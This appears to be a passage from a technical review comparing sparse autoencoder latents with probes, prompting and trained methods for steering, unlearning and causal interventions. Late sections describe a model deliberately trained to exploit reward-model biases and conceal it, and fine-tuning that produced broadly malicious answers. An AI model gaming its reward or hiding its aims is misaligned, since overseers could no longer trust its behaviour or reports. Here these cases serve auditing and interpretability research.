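If a latent is active on half the posts about baseball, its score is 0.40 with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but only 0.09 with a rate of 1%. The method therefore ranks latents that miss some posts above latents that are active on the wrong ones. Jørgensen and Hansen also require at least 50 posts for a tag and a minimum output score for a latent. They keep the 50 best pairs from each of 11 sites.

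On Gemma-2-9B, latents chosen this way steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA for several of the sites. They still did worse than prompting. The researchers set some of the method's parameters using steering results, but they held out one of the two layers and four of the sites.

Three differences from AxBench make the comparison with LoRA doubtful. The biggest is how the concepts are chosen. In AxBench, each method has to steer towards a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen instead search about 131,000 latents and every common tag for the best-fitting pairs, which shows what an SAE can do at its best. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find it isn't among the 50.

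The tags are also easier than AxBench's concepts. Prompting scored higher on them too, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is simpler to understand than a typical automatic label. LoRA would probably have scored higher as well, but nobody trained it on these tags, so its score in the comparison comes from AxBench's concepts. In AxBench, a related fine-tuning method called LoReFT outperformed LoRA, scoring 0.777 and 0.764 on the two layers of the 9B model, compared with LoRA's 0.602 and 0.580.

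Steering strength is a smaller matter. Jørgensen and Hansen set a separate strength for each latent. AxBench also chose one for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used a single strength for all latents. AxBench had only five answers to choose from, while Jørgensen and Hansen used 15 at a time, so their choices should be better. This doesn't seem to explain much, because when they evaluated 100 random latents with the usual automatic labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench.

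The use of labels explains more. The method is supervised and needs a large collection of tagged posts. That removes one of the usual reasons for preferring an SAE, although the tags already existed and one collection serves thousands of latents. The result is still interesting because removing the output score made little difference, which means that latents that matched a tag well mostly did steer towards it. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' view that good detectors are poor for steering. Both could be right if the strict matching score leaves only the few latents that are good at detecting and steering, but neither study tests this.

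Jørgensen and Hansen also question the judge. They found several answers that clearly contained the concept, or something close to it, but that the judge still gave a zero for it. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people would rate some answers more generously, but showed no clear bias for or against any method. They don't recommend steering with latents in products, which they call "controlled damage" to the model. They see steering mainly as a way to check that a latent's label is right.

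### Better supervised steering

Supervised methods have also improved since AxBench. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* uses 72 pairs of training answers for each concept. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, but only one contains the concept, and the method learns to make the model prefer that one. A steering direction trained only on answers with the concept can also pick up features common to any good answer, and the pairs make it easier to separate the concept from those features.

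Some of the gap in the original table may also have come from how carefully people tuned each method. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) retrained LoRA for all 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, choosing the learning rate for each concept by the steering score on the other 499. With the benchmark's judge and its prompts unchanged, LoRA scored 0.914, whereas AxBench had reported about 0.64 for LoRA and about 0.71 for prompting on the same model. A simpler trained adapter, the "shift adapter", scored 0.867. Compared with that, a score of 0.33 for well-chosen latents on the same model looks weak, even allowing for the different concepts.

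Prompting is still the best method on the larger model. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on Gemma-2-9B and got a score of 1.079, against 1.075 in AxBench. The prompts, which GPT-4o-mini wrote separately for each concept, average 93 tokens. So prompting needs only a fairly short instruction for each concept, without training or access to the activations.

There is one more favourable result for sparse features. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) does not pick a latent at all. It adjusts sparse features by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly making the small change that most increases a target score. The targets are the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that runs from remembering to creating. Under AxBench's scoring, this did better than optimising dense activations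 on five of the six levels:

| Level | Sparse features | Dense activations |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| Create | 0.764 | 0.697 |
| Evaluate | 1.399 | 1.389 |

Every method scored below 0.51 on "remember", because the model tends to elaborate when it should only recall. Six styles of answer are a much narrower test than 500 concepts, and the lead on "evaluate" is negligible. But the comparison is fairer than most, because both sides get an optimiser and a target. The results suggest an SAE may be more useful as a set of coordinates for a supervised method than as a source of ready-made directions.

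### Stopping a model from writing regular expressions

A case study by Karvonen and colleagues is the best example of using latents to solve a practical steering problem. The company Benchify used a language model to write fuzz tests, which try many unusual inputs on a program to find bugs. It didn't want the tests to contain regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text), but the model kept including them. Benchify had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers.

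Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents to detect regular expressions and to steer the model away from them. The latents did better than directions from supervised probes, which the researchers trained on datasets they had built for the purpose. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks called this the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice, if the result holds up. He attributes the result to the difficulty of getting good training data for the probes, and to steering with latents having fewer side effects than the alternatives.

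The second reason surprised Marks, who would have expected a prompt to be more precise. AxBench's results also suggest that it would be. But Benchify's instructions were already so long that the model had trouble following them all, and whenever somebody fixed the regular expressions by adding an instruction, something else went wrong. AxBench's prompts add one demand to an ordinary instruction, so a prompt that works well there might fail as the twentieth item in a list. Marks guesses that larger models will follow such lists better and that this particular problem will then disappear.

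He was less sure about the probes. He thought the data would be tedious but possible to collect, and he saw about a 30% chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their datasets. Somebody skilled at generating synthetic examples might have trained a better probe. Another reader pointed out that regular expressions are easy to spot in the output, so the company could discard any block of code that contains one and generate it again. Marks thought this was worth testing. Benchify has not put the SAE method into production because it had other priorities.

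### Removing knowledge about biological weapons

Steering can also push a model away from a subject. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology this way. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions the model got right under all 24 orderings of the four options.

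One experiment used a latent for evolution and natural selection on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero changed nothing, and the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. At about −20, it gave a wrong answer with equally high probability. The activation probably carries the same information in other latents and in the reconstruction error, so the model can still answer correctly without the one latent, whereas a large negative value overrides the remaining information.

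To affect many questions at once, they needed more latents. They discarded any latent that was often active on Wikipedia text and ranked the rest by how often they were active on text related to bioweapons. They then tried setting the top 10, 20 or 50 latents to a negative value wherever those latents were active, and found that 10 worked best.

Farrell and colleagues compared their method with RMU, which fine-tunes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. On Gemma-2-2B, both methods could remove a similar amount of knowledge. Intervening on the latents did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues conclude that SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to improve before their method could compete with fine-tuning.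 Their method also leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it could only help where users have no access to the weights.

RMU may not remove knowledge cleanly either. After RMU, an older Gemma model answered "A" to 62% of the questions, up from 25%. This looks more like damage to the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions than a loss of biology knowledge.

In a later study, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), the best SAE method reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 58.6% to 27.2%, and RMU reduced it to 31.5%. Guessing would give 25%. On a score that combines forgetting with keeping general knowledge, the SAE method got 0.823 and RMU 0.807. But RMU kept all of the general knowledge and the SAE method lost a noticeable amount, so which method ranks higher depends on how much weight forgetting gets relative to keeping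 general knowledge.

Farrell and colleagues also ran a control in which they used the biology latents only to decide when to intervene, then pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen latents. On Gemma-2-2B this worked much less well than using the biology latents' own directions, but on the older model it worked just as well. In the older model, the SAE seems to have served as a detector that triggered a disruption, and almost any disruption would have worked. A successful change to the output is therefore weak evidence that a latent carries the knowledge in question. Interchange interventions are meant to provide stronger evidence.

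## Changing one variable inside the model

In an interchange intervention, researchers replace the values of some features with the values they take on another input, and predict how the model's answer should change. Suppose some features carry a model's knowledge of which country Paris is in. Giving them the values they take for Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan, but the model should still answer "Europe" when asked which continent Paris is in. Features that pass both parts of the test mediate the concept, meaning that the model's knowledge of it reaches the output through them.

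On these tests, a supervised method that learns its own features has mostly done best. SAE latents have usually done no better than the raw entries of the activation, with one notable exception.

### The carried one

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a test on two-digit addition. The test starts from a guess about how a model adds, written as a small causal model. The causal model adds the ones digits, carries a one if the sum is 10 or more, and then adds the tens digits and the carry.

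For "17+25=", the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For "30+47=", the carry is 0. If part of the activation holds the carry, a researcher can run the language model on "17+25=" and replace that part with its value from "30+47=". The tens digit should then become $1+2+0=3$, and the model should answer 32.

Other answers would show how the swap failed. An answer of 42 would mean it had no effect, 77 would mean it copied the whole answer from the second sum, and 72 would mean it copied the tens digit instead of the carry.

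Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that come out as predicted. Over a set $D$ of pairs, each with a base input $b$ and a second input $c$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{model's answer after the swap}=\text{causal model's answer after the swap}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

### Learning what to swap

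Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the activation to swap. It looks for $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. If $x_b$ and $x_c$ are the activations for the two inputs, the swap produces

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_b+UU^\top(x_c-x_b)$$

The product $UU^\top(x_c-x_b)$ is the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. The swap leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. Training starts from random directions. Each step makes the swap, runs the rest of the language model, compares the output with the causal model's answer, and adjusts $U$ to make that answer more likely.

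The number of directions can be large. For facts about cities, Mueller and colleagues used an eighth of the activation's dimensions, or 512 directions in Llama-3.1-8B. For the carry, they used 16.

SAE latents already exist, so the method only has to choose among them. A learned mask gives each latent a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and produces

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_b+\sum_i m_i\left(f_i(x_c)-f_i(x_b)\right)W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

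Training adjusts the mask on the same pairs and gradually pushes each $m_i$ towards 0 or 1, so that each latent ends up either swapped or left alone. A mask can also select among principal components or the activation's raw entries, which this literature calls neurons.

Both methods therefore use supervision, but DAS uses it to build features, while a mask uses it only to select from existing ones. DAS also has far more free parameters. For a fact about cities in Llama, it learns about two million ($512\times4{,}096$), while a mask on the raw entries learns 4,096.

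SAE latents have an extra disadvantage, because the swap leaves the base input's reconstruction error in place. If the errors on the two inputs are $e_b$ and $e_c$, swapping every latent gives $x_c-e_c+e_b$, whereas swapping every raw entry gives exactly $x_c$. If the error on "Paris" contains some information about France, no choice of latents can remove it.

### Results on the benchmark

Besides addition, the benchmark covers multiple-choice questions and facts about cities. For the multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. If so, replacing that position with the one from a question whose second option is correct should make the model give the letter of the second option in the original question.

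The city facts come from RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that covers each city's country, continent and language. Half the prompts are about the swapped attribute, so the answer should change, and half are about another attribute, so it should stay the same. Replacing the whole activation can't do well because it changes every attribute at once.

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and a similar public collection for Llama. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (%) for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two columns show results for the position of the right answer, on simple questions about object colours and on school science questions.

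| Method | Position, colours | Position, science | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Mask on raw entries | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Mask on principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Mask on SAE latents | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
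| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

DAS had the highest average score across layers for every variable and model except the carry in Gemma-2-2B, where all the methods were at chance. Its lead is less consistent at the best layer, partly because some variables, such as the letter of the answer, are trivial to find there. At the last layer, the final token's activation already determines the output, so replacing all of it is certain to work.

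Across both models, the benchmark has 16 comparisons between masks on SAE latents and masks on raw entries. Averaged over layers, the masks on latents scored lower in all 16, by about seven points on average. At the best layer, they scored higher in three comparisons, by one point each. For the position of the right answer in Llama, masking latents at the best layer for that method scored lower than replacing the whole activation at its own best layer.

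Mueller and colleagues describe SAE latents as the weakest option apart from replacing the whole activation. Their layer averages are slightly more favorable to latents than this description suggests, since latents outperformed principal components in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but at the best layer principal components were usually ahead. The comparison with raw entries is stronger evidence against SAEs, because an SAE is supposed to improve on them.

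None of the methods convincingly found a carry. In Llama, DAS at first seemed to find one in the middle layers, but only with pairs such as "17+75=" and "11+71=". The first sum, 92, has a carry, and the second, 82, does not. Removing the carry from the first sum gives 82, but so does copying the tens digit from the second. DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer. DAS failed completely when Mueller and colleagues used random pairs, which separate the two explanations.

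The models may not use a carry, or they may represent it in a way that no set of directions captures. A low score on this variable is therefore weak evidence about the quality of an SAE. The city facts are better evidence, because DAS shows that a set of directions can capture them.

### Extending DAS

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran an open competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the part on causal variables. The team submitted two extensions of DAS that pass the features through non-linear functions during training. One used a small neural network, and the other used only a function that squashes large values.

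The simpler version had higher layer averages than DAS on city facts in Llama, scoring 84 against 75 for continent, 70 against 58 for country and 72 against 63 for language. The neural network did about as well. On the carry, the simpler version scored 53 and DAS 54. Nobody submitted a method based on SAEs, so the gap between supervised features and SAE latents grew, and it is now 20 points for a city's country in Llama.

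Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. The function may learn to compute the variable itself, much as a powerful probe can learn a task instead of reading the answer from the activation. The simpler version is less open to this objection. Its failure on the carry is mildly reassuring, because a method that could produce variables the model lacks should have been able to produce the carry.

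### Countries and continents in GPT-2

In an earlier test, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) also found that latents did no better than raw entries (*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*). They used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small could correctly name, and tried to change the model's answer for the country without changing its answer for the continent, or the reverse. Each score averages the accuracy on the fact that should change and the accuracy on the fact that should not.

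The table gives the scores for changing the country at two layers. The scores for changing the continent were similar.

| Features | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 |
| Raw entries | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom's standard SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Two SAEs from Apollo Research | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

A score of about 70 is worse than it sounds. To change the country at layer 1, the mask on raw entries swapped 89% of them. The country came out right 96% of the time, but the continent only 46%. Swapping every entry would give much the same result if just under half the pairs of cities share a continent, because the continent would be right only for those pairs. To change the continent, the mask swapped only 12% of the entries, and the continent came out right 48% of the time, which is what swapping almost nothing would give. The two facts therefore seem hardly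 separated in the raw entries, and the best SAE tied with a method that was close to failing.

DAS shows that separating them was possible. An SAE whose latents covered the same directions would have done equally well. But the test was easy for every method because the same 40 cities appeared in training and testing.

Poor reconstruction explains some of the losses. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced GPT-2's layer 1 activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and made no swap, the model answered 95% of the country questions correctly with OpenAI's SAE, 56% with Bloom's, and 1% with one of the Apollo SAEs. Yet swaps using that same Apollo SAE gave the right country 86% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the 1%, so the Apollo figures should be treated with some caution.

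### Who received the book?

The best result for SAEs on this kind of test comes from indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier research had worked out how GPT-2 small does this. Some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, detect the repeated name and its position. Others then avoid that name and copy the remaining one.

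Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a supervised dictionary for the task. It has a vector for each possible indirect object, each possible subject and each order of the two names. The vector for "Mary is the indirect object" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. To change Mary to Mike, they subtract Mary's vector and add Mike's:

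$$x_{\text{new}}=x-v_{\text{Mary}}+v_{\text{Mike}}$$

The same edits were then attempted with SAE latents, by removing some that were active on the original sentence and adding some from the sentence with the new name. SAEs trained on sentences from the task needed fewer latents than SAEs trained on web text, but neither kind controlled the model as well as the supervised dictionary.

They also found two faults in the SAEs trained on the task. When an activation contained two relevant attributes, the SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger effect on the activation, even if the difference was slight. The SAEs also tended to split a binary attribute, such as which name comes first, into many latents with no clear meaning.

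Later in 2024, however, Makelov reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* that better-chosen SAEs could nearly match the supervised dictionary, with TopK SAEs performing best. The improvement came from newer designs, more careful training and a method of picking the SAE for each part of the model that took little compute. The method kept the SAE whose edited activations came closest to the activation for the sentence with the new name.

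Makelov's result is compatible with the benchmark's, because his test was more favorable to SAEs. His SAEs learned from 20,000 sentences of the same kind as those in the test, while the benchmark used general-purpose SAEs. For each sentence, he also searched for the latents that would bring the activation closest to the desired one, while the benchmark's mask has to use one set for every input. His supervised dictionary was a set of simple averages and, unlike DAS, was not trained for its effect on the output.

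The edits were noticeably worse when latents were chosen by what they represent instead of by how close they brought the activation to the target. That matters to anyone who hopes to edit a model by reading descriptions of latents. The benchmark includes indirect object identification but reports no SAE score for that task, so it doesn't show whether the result holds under the benchmark's rules.

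### Regions instead of directions

The benchmark's verdict on SAEs doesn't extend to every method that learns features without labels. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that divides the space of activations into regions. Each region has a centre $\mu_k$ and a few directions of its own, the columns of $W_k$, along which activations in that region vary most. An activation in region $k$ is then approximately

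$$x\approx\mu_k+W_kz$$

where $z$ gives its position within the region. In Llama, for example, one region covers genres of fiction. Moving an activation towards its centre makes words like "thriller" and "comedy" more likely, while the region's own directions separate television series from detective stories. An SAE, by contrast, has one list of directions for the whole space.

Shafran and colleagues tested MFA on the benchmark with the usual learned mask, which here chooses among centres and local directions. Accuracies (%) were:

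| Model and variable | SAE latents | Raw entries | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 71.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 58.9 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 56.1 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, position of answer | 64.9 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 56.8 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
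| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 57.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, position of answer | 65.6 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA outperformed SAE latents on all eight variables, raw entries on five, and DAS on two. It beat DAS only on the continent, in both cases, and was far behind DAS on the position of the right answer.

When the researchers removed the local directions from the choice in Gemma, leaving only the centres, accuracy on the city facts hardly changed, but accuracy on the position of the answer fell from 80% to 39%. Activations for European cities may lie in different regions from those for Asian cities, in which case swapping the region swaps the continent. The position of an answer seems to be a finer distinction within a region.

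The comparison favours MFA because Shafran and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's own training prompts, while the SAEs were trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues found that training on the task helped SAEs too, so part of MFA's lead may come from the data rather than its use of regions. Training an SAE on the same prompts would show how much of the lead comes from the data.

### Readable is not the same as used

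The benchmark tested DAS but no linear probes, so DAS's success doesn't show that probes would also do well. Both methods use supervision to find directions, but DAS is trained to make the swap produce the right output, while a probe is trained only to predict a label. In AxBench, the linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts and the worst at steering.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example in which part of an activation predicts a model's output without affecting it. Suppose two entries of the activation are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first entry predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that entry has no effect. More ordinary text wouldn't reveal this, because the two entries never differ in it. Guo and colleagues prove more generally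 that observations alone can't determine the effect of moving the activation in a direction along which the observed examples don't vary.

They measured how much this matters on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. For each latent they fitted a one-variable probe, which predicts the log-probability of the correct answer from the final token's activation along the latent's decoder direction. The slope of this probe implies how much the answer should change if someone adds that direction. They compared it with an estimate from the model's gradient $\nabla F$, which gives the effect of a very small change:

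$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\right]$$

Here $F$ is the log-probability of the answer, $\Delta(x)$ is the planned change to the activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts.

In the median case, the gradient predicted an effect only 3% to 5% as large as the probe implied. Small changes to the activation had almost exactly the effect the gradient predicted. For changes as large as the latent's highest observed value, the gradient still nearly always predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but at five times that size its predictions were badly off for most latents.

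They also removed latents one at a time. The gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe's figures look worse than guessing because a prediction of no effect counts as wrong. Many latents are never active on the final token, the only one the probe reads, so it predicts that removing them will do nothing. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects.

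These probes differ from the harm and deception detectors in earlier tests because they predict the model's own output from a single direction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a more typical probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*. It uses layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B's chat version to classify whether a statement is true, and its AUROC was 0.98 even when the prompt told the model to answer falsely.

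One ranking of the 16,384 latents in a Gemma Scope SAE used the alignment between each latent's decoder direction and the probe, $|w\cdot W^{\text{dec}}_i|$. A second ranking used how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to a small change in the latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance alone would give fewer than one.

They then removed various parts of the activation and counted how often the model switched its answer:

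| What they removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 latents high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% |

The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. Removing the probe's direction switched far more answers than removing random latents, so the model does use something in that direction. But more than 80% of answers stayed the same, so an AUROC of 0.98 was a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. Removing the latents that were high in both rankings didn't make the model honest. Almost all the switches were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

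The study's clearest result is that alignment with a probe is a bad way to choose latents for an intervention. A latent can point in exactly the probe's direction and still be inactive on every statement, so removing it changes nothing. The second row of the table takes activity into account, and its 16 latents had almost as much effect as the whole direction. The latents high in both rankings also had a smaller advantage when the researchers made the rankings on half the statements and tested on the other half. In that test, removing them switched 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for latents that ranked high only for the probe.

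Gradients gave weak results for Tiwari and colleagues but strong ones for Guo and colleagues, possibly because the two studies used them differently. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by gradient alone. Guo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the size of the change, which for removing a latent is the latent's own value. Suppose one latent has a gradient of 5 and a typical value of 0.01, and another has a gradient of 0.5 and a typical value of 4. The first ranks higher by gradient, but removing it changes the output by only about 0.05, while removing the second changes it by about 2. On every task and model that Guo and colleagues tried, sets of up to ten latents chosen by this product had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by probe slope.

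## Finding problems for which nobody has labels

All the comparisons so far began with a target that someone had named, such as harmful intent or the country a city is in. A probe needs such a target and labelled examples of it. But someone checking a dataset for mistakes, or a model for hidden aims, doesn't know in advance what to label. An SAE may be more useful there, because it supplies a list of candidate features to read through. In several of the best-known cases, though, a simpler search would have found the same thing.

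### Mistakes in datasets

While preparing their harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues found that a latent for question marks helped to separate the two classes. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a question mark was enough to identify a prompt as harmless. If 40% of harmless prompts contained a question mark and no harmful prompt did, a classifier that used only question marks would have an AUROC of 0.70 without detecting anything about harm.

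The researchers found a real fault by using the latent, but counting how often each word and punctuation mark occurs in the two classes would also have revealed it. Counting takes seconds and needs no access to the model.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such faults more systematically. For each of their 113 datasets, they found the single latent that classified best and had GPT-4o describe it. Some descriptions didn't fit the task. The best latent for recognising Italian places had an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". That description must be wrong, since a latent that accurate has to respond to Italian things. The best latent for headlines from Barack Obama's presidency had an AUROC of 0.782 and a description about strings of numbers. Here, the dataset may contain a spurious cue. A description that doesn't fit is therefore only a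 reason to look at the texts.

Two of the datasets had clear problems. One was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent with an AUROC of 0.76 seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences that activated it looked ungrammatical despite being labelled grammatical. The researchers had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the original label for 25% of them. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the models may have classified too many sentences as ungrammatical.

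Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same problem with ordinary logistic regression. They listed the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that the probe classified as ungrammatical, and most of these really were ungrammatical. A probe trained on faulty labels can still find the mistakes if they follow no simple pattern, because a linear classifier then mostly learns the pattern in the correct labels and disagrees with the exceptions.

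The latent did seem to have one advantage, because on the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned, it was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But on all the sentences together, the three classifiers and the original labels agreed with the vote about equally often. A classifier that is exactly as accurate as the labels must be right in half of its disagreements with them and wrong in the other half. So the latent found more wrong labels than the other classifiers did, but it also disagreed with more correct ones.

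In the other faulty dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A latent that is active mainly on full stops and other punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The probes read only the last token, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. To see whether a dense probe would also have revealed this, the researchers ran one over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The tokens it scored highest were punctuation, though counting the texts' last characters would have revealed the pattern even faster.

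Kantamneni and colleagues still see two advantages for latents. Interpreting them takes less work because websites such as Neuronpedia already have descriptions of many public SAEs' latents. A sparse probe also uses several latents that can be interpreted one by one, whereas a dense probe has a single direction that mostly reveals the dominant cue. The best example of the second advantage is the academic-formatting shortcut in the bioweapons study, which researchers found only through the latents.

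### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and then asked four teams to discover it.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training text included invented documents about a supposed study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases and to hide that it was doing so. It then exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

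Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. With the SAE, they could trace a suspicious answer to its cause by seeing which latents were active on the answer, then reading the training texts that activated those latents most strongly.

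That route leads to a document, and semantic search, which matches texts by meaning, can also find documents. When Bricken and other Anthropic researchers later gave the game to AI agents, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model and failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from another Anthropic team, raises the concern that the SAE was essentially a complicated form of semantic search.

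Their own version of the game supports this. Agents that could search only the early training text, which held the invented documents, often searched for something like "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they assumed that the fault came from later stages of training and mostly searched the data from those stages. An SAE doesn't need a query, which should help when nobody can guess the right words. In this game, however, "reward model" was an easy guess for an auditor who knew how companies train language models.

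### The "misaligned persona" latent

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, can start to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used an SAE to investigate why this happens in GPT-4o. They ranked the SAE's latents by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the top ones to see which affected misaligned behaviour.

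The strongest latent was called the "toxic persona". The texts that activated it most included quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original model give misaligned answers, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models give fewer. These results suggested that fine-tuning had caused the misalignment by bringing out a type of character the model had already learned from its training text.

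Finding the latent required no labeled examples of toxic characters, but it did require two versions of a model, one known to misbehave, and a way to grade answers as misaligned. Anyone with those can also compute a difference-in-means direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues did so for an open model in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using the model's misaligned and aligned answers. Removing that one direction greatly reduced the misalignment, including in versions of the model fine-tuned on different data.

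The simpler method was therefore enough to control the behaviour, and the SAE added the explanation. A researcher might have reached the same explanation by looking for texts that activate the difference-in-means direction, as Goodfire later did for reward hacking. The two studies used different models, so they don't show which approach is more reliable.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

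*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs do well at discovering unknown concepts and badly at acting on known ones, as in detecting harmful intent or steering towards gambling. Someone who can name a concept can write a prompt about it or collect examples, and these methods usually work better than an SAE. If the concept is unknown, there is nothing to prompt for or label, but an SAE can list candidates, and a person can pick out the ones that matter.

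An SAE's faults also matter less for discovery than for detection. A latent that misses half the cases of a concept is a poor detector, but it can still draw someone's attention to the concept. The "living room" latent was poor at detecting the phrase in French, but anyone who read its description would have learned that living rooms were relevant. They could then have collected examples in several languages and trained a probe.

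Their best evidence comes from studying text rather than language models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), from some of the same researchers, describes HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what distinguishes, say, popular headlines from unpopular ones. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selects latents that predict popularity, and has a language model describe them. On real datasets it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives. It used a tenth to a hundredth of the compute of recent methods in which a language model proposes the hypotheses.

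Discovery and action are less clearly separated than the title suggests. HypotheSAEs requires labels for which headlines were popular, and Kantamneni and colleagues used datasets' labels to find the latents that revealed faults in those datasets. In both cases, people had labels for an outcome but not for its cause. This situation is common, and it may be a better description of where SAEs help than "unknown concepts".

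Discovery is also harder to score than detection. Researchers can count a detector's misses on a labelled test set, but nobody knows how many important concepts an SAE failed to find. The auditing game is valuable because its designers knew what there was to find, and in that game the SAE trained on general data did not reveal it.

### Removing a cue that no labels isolate

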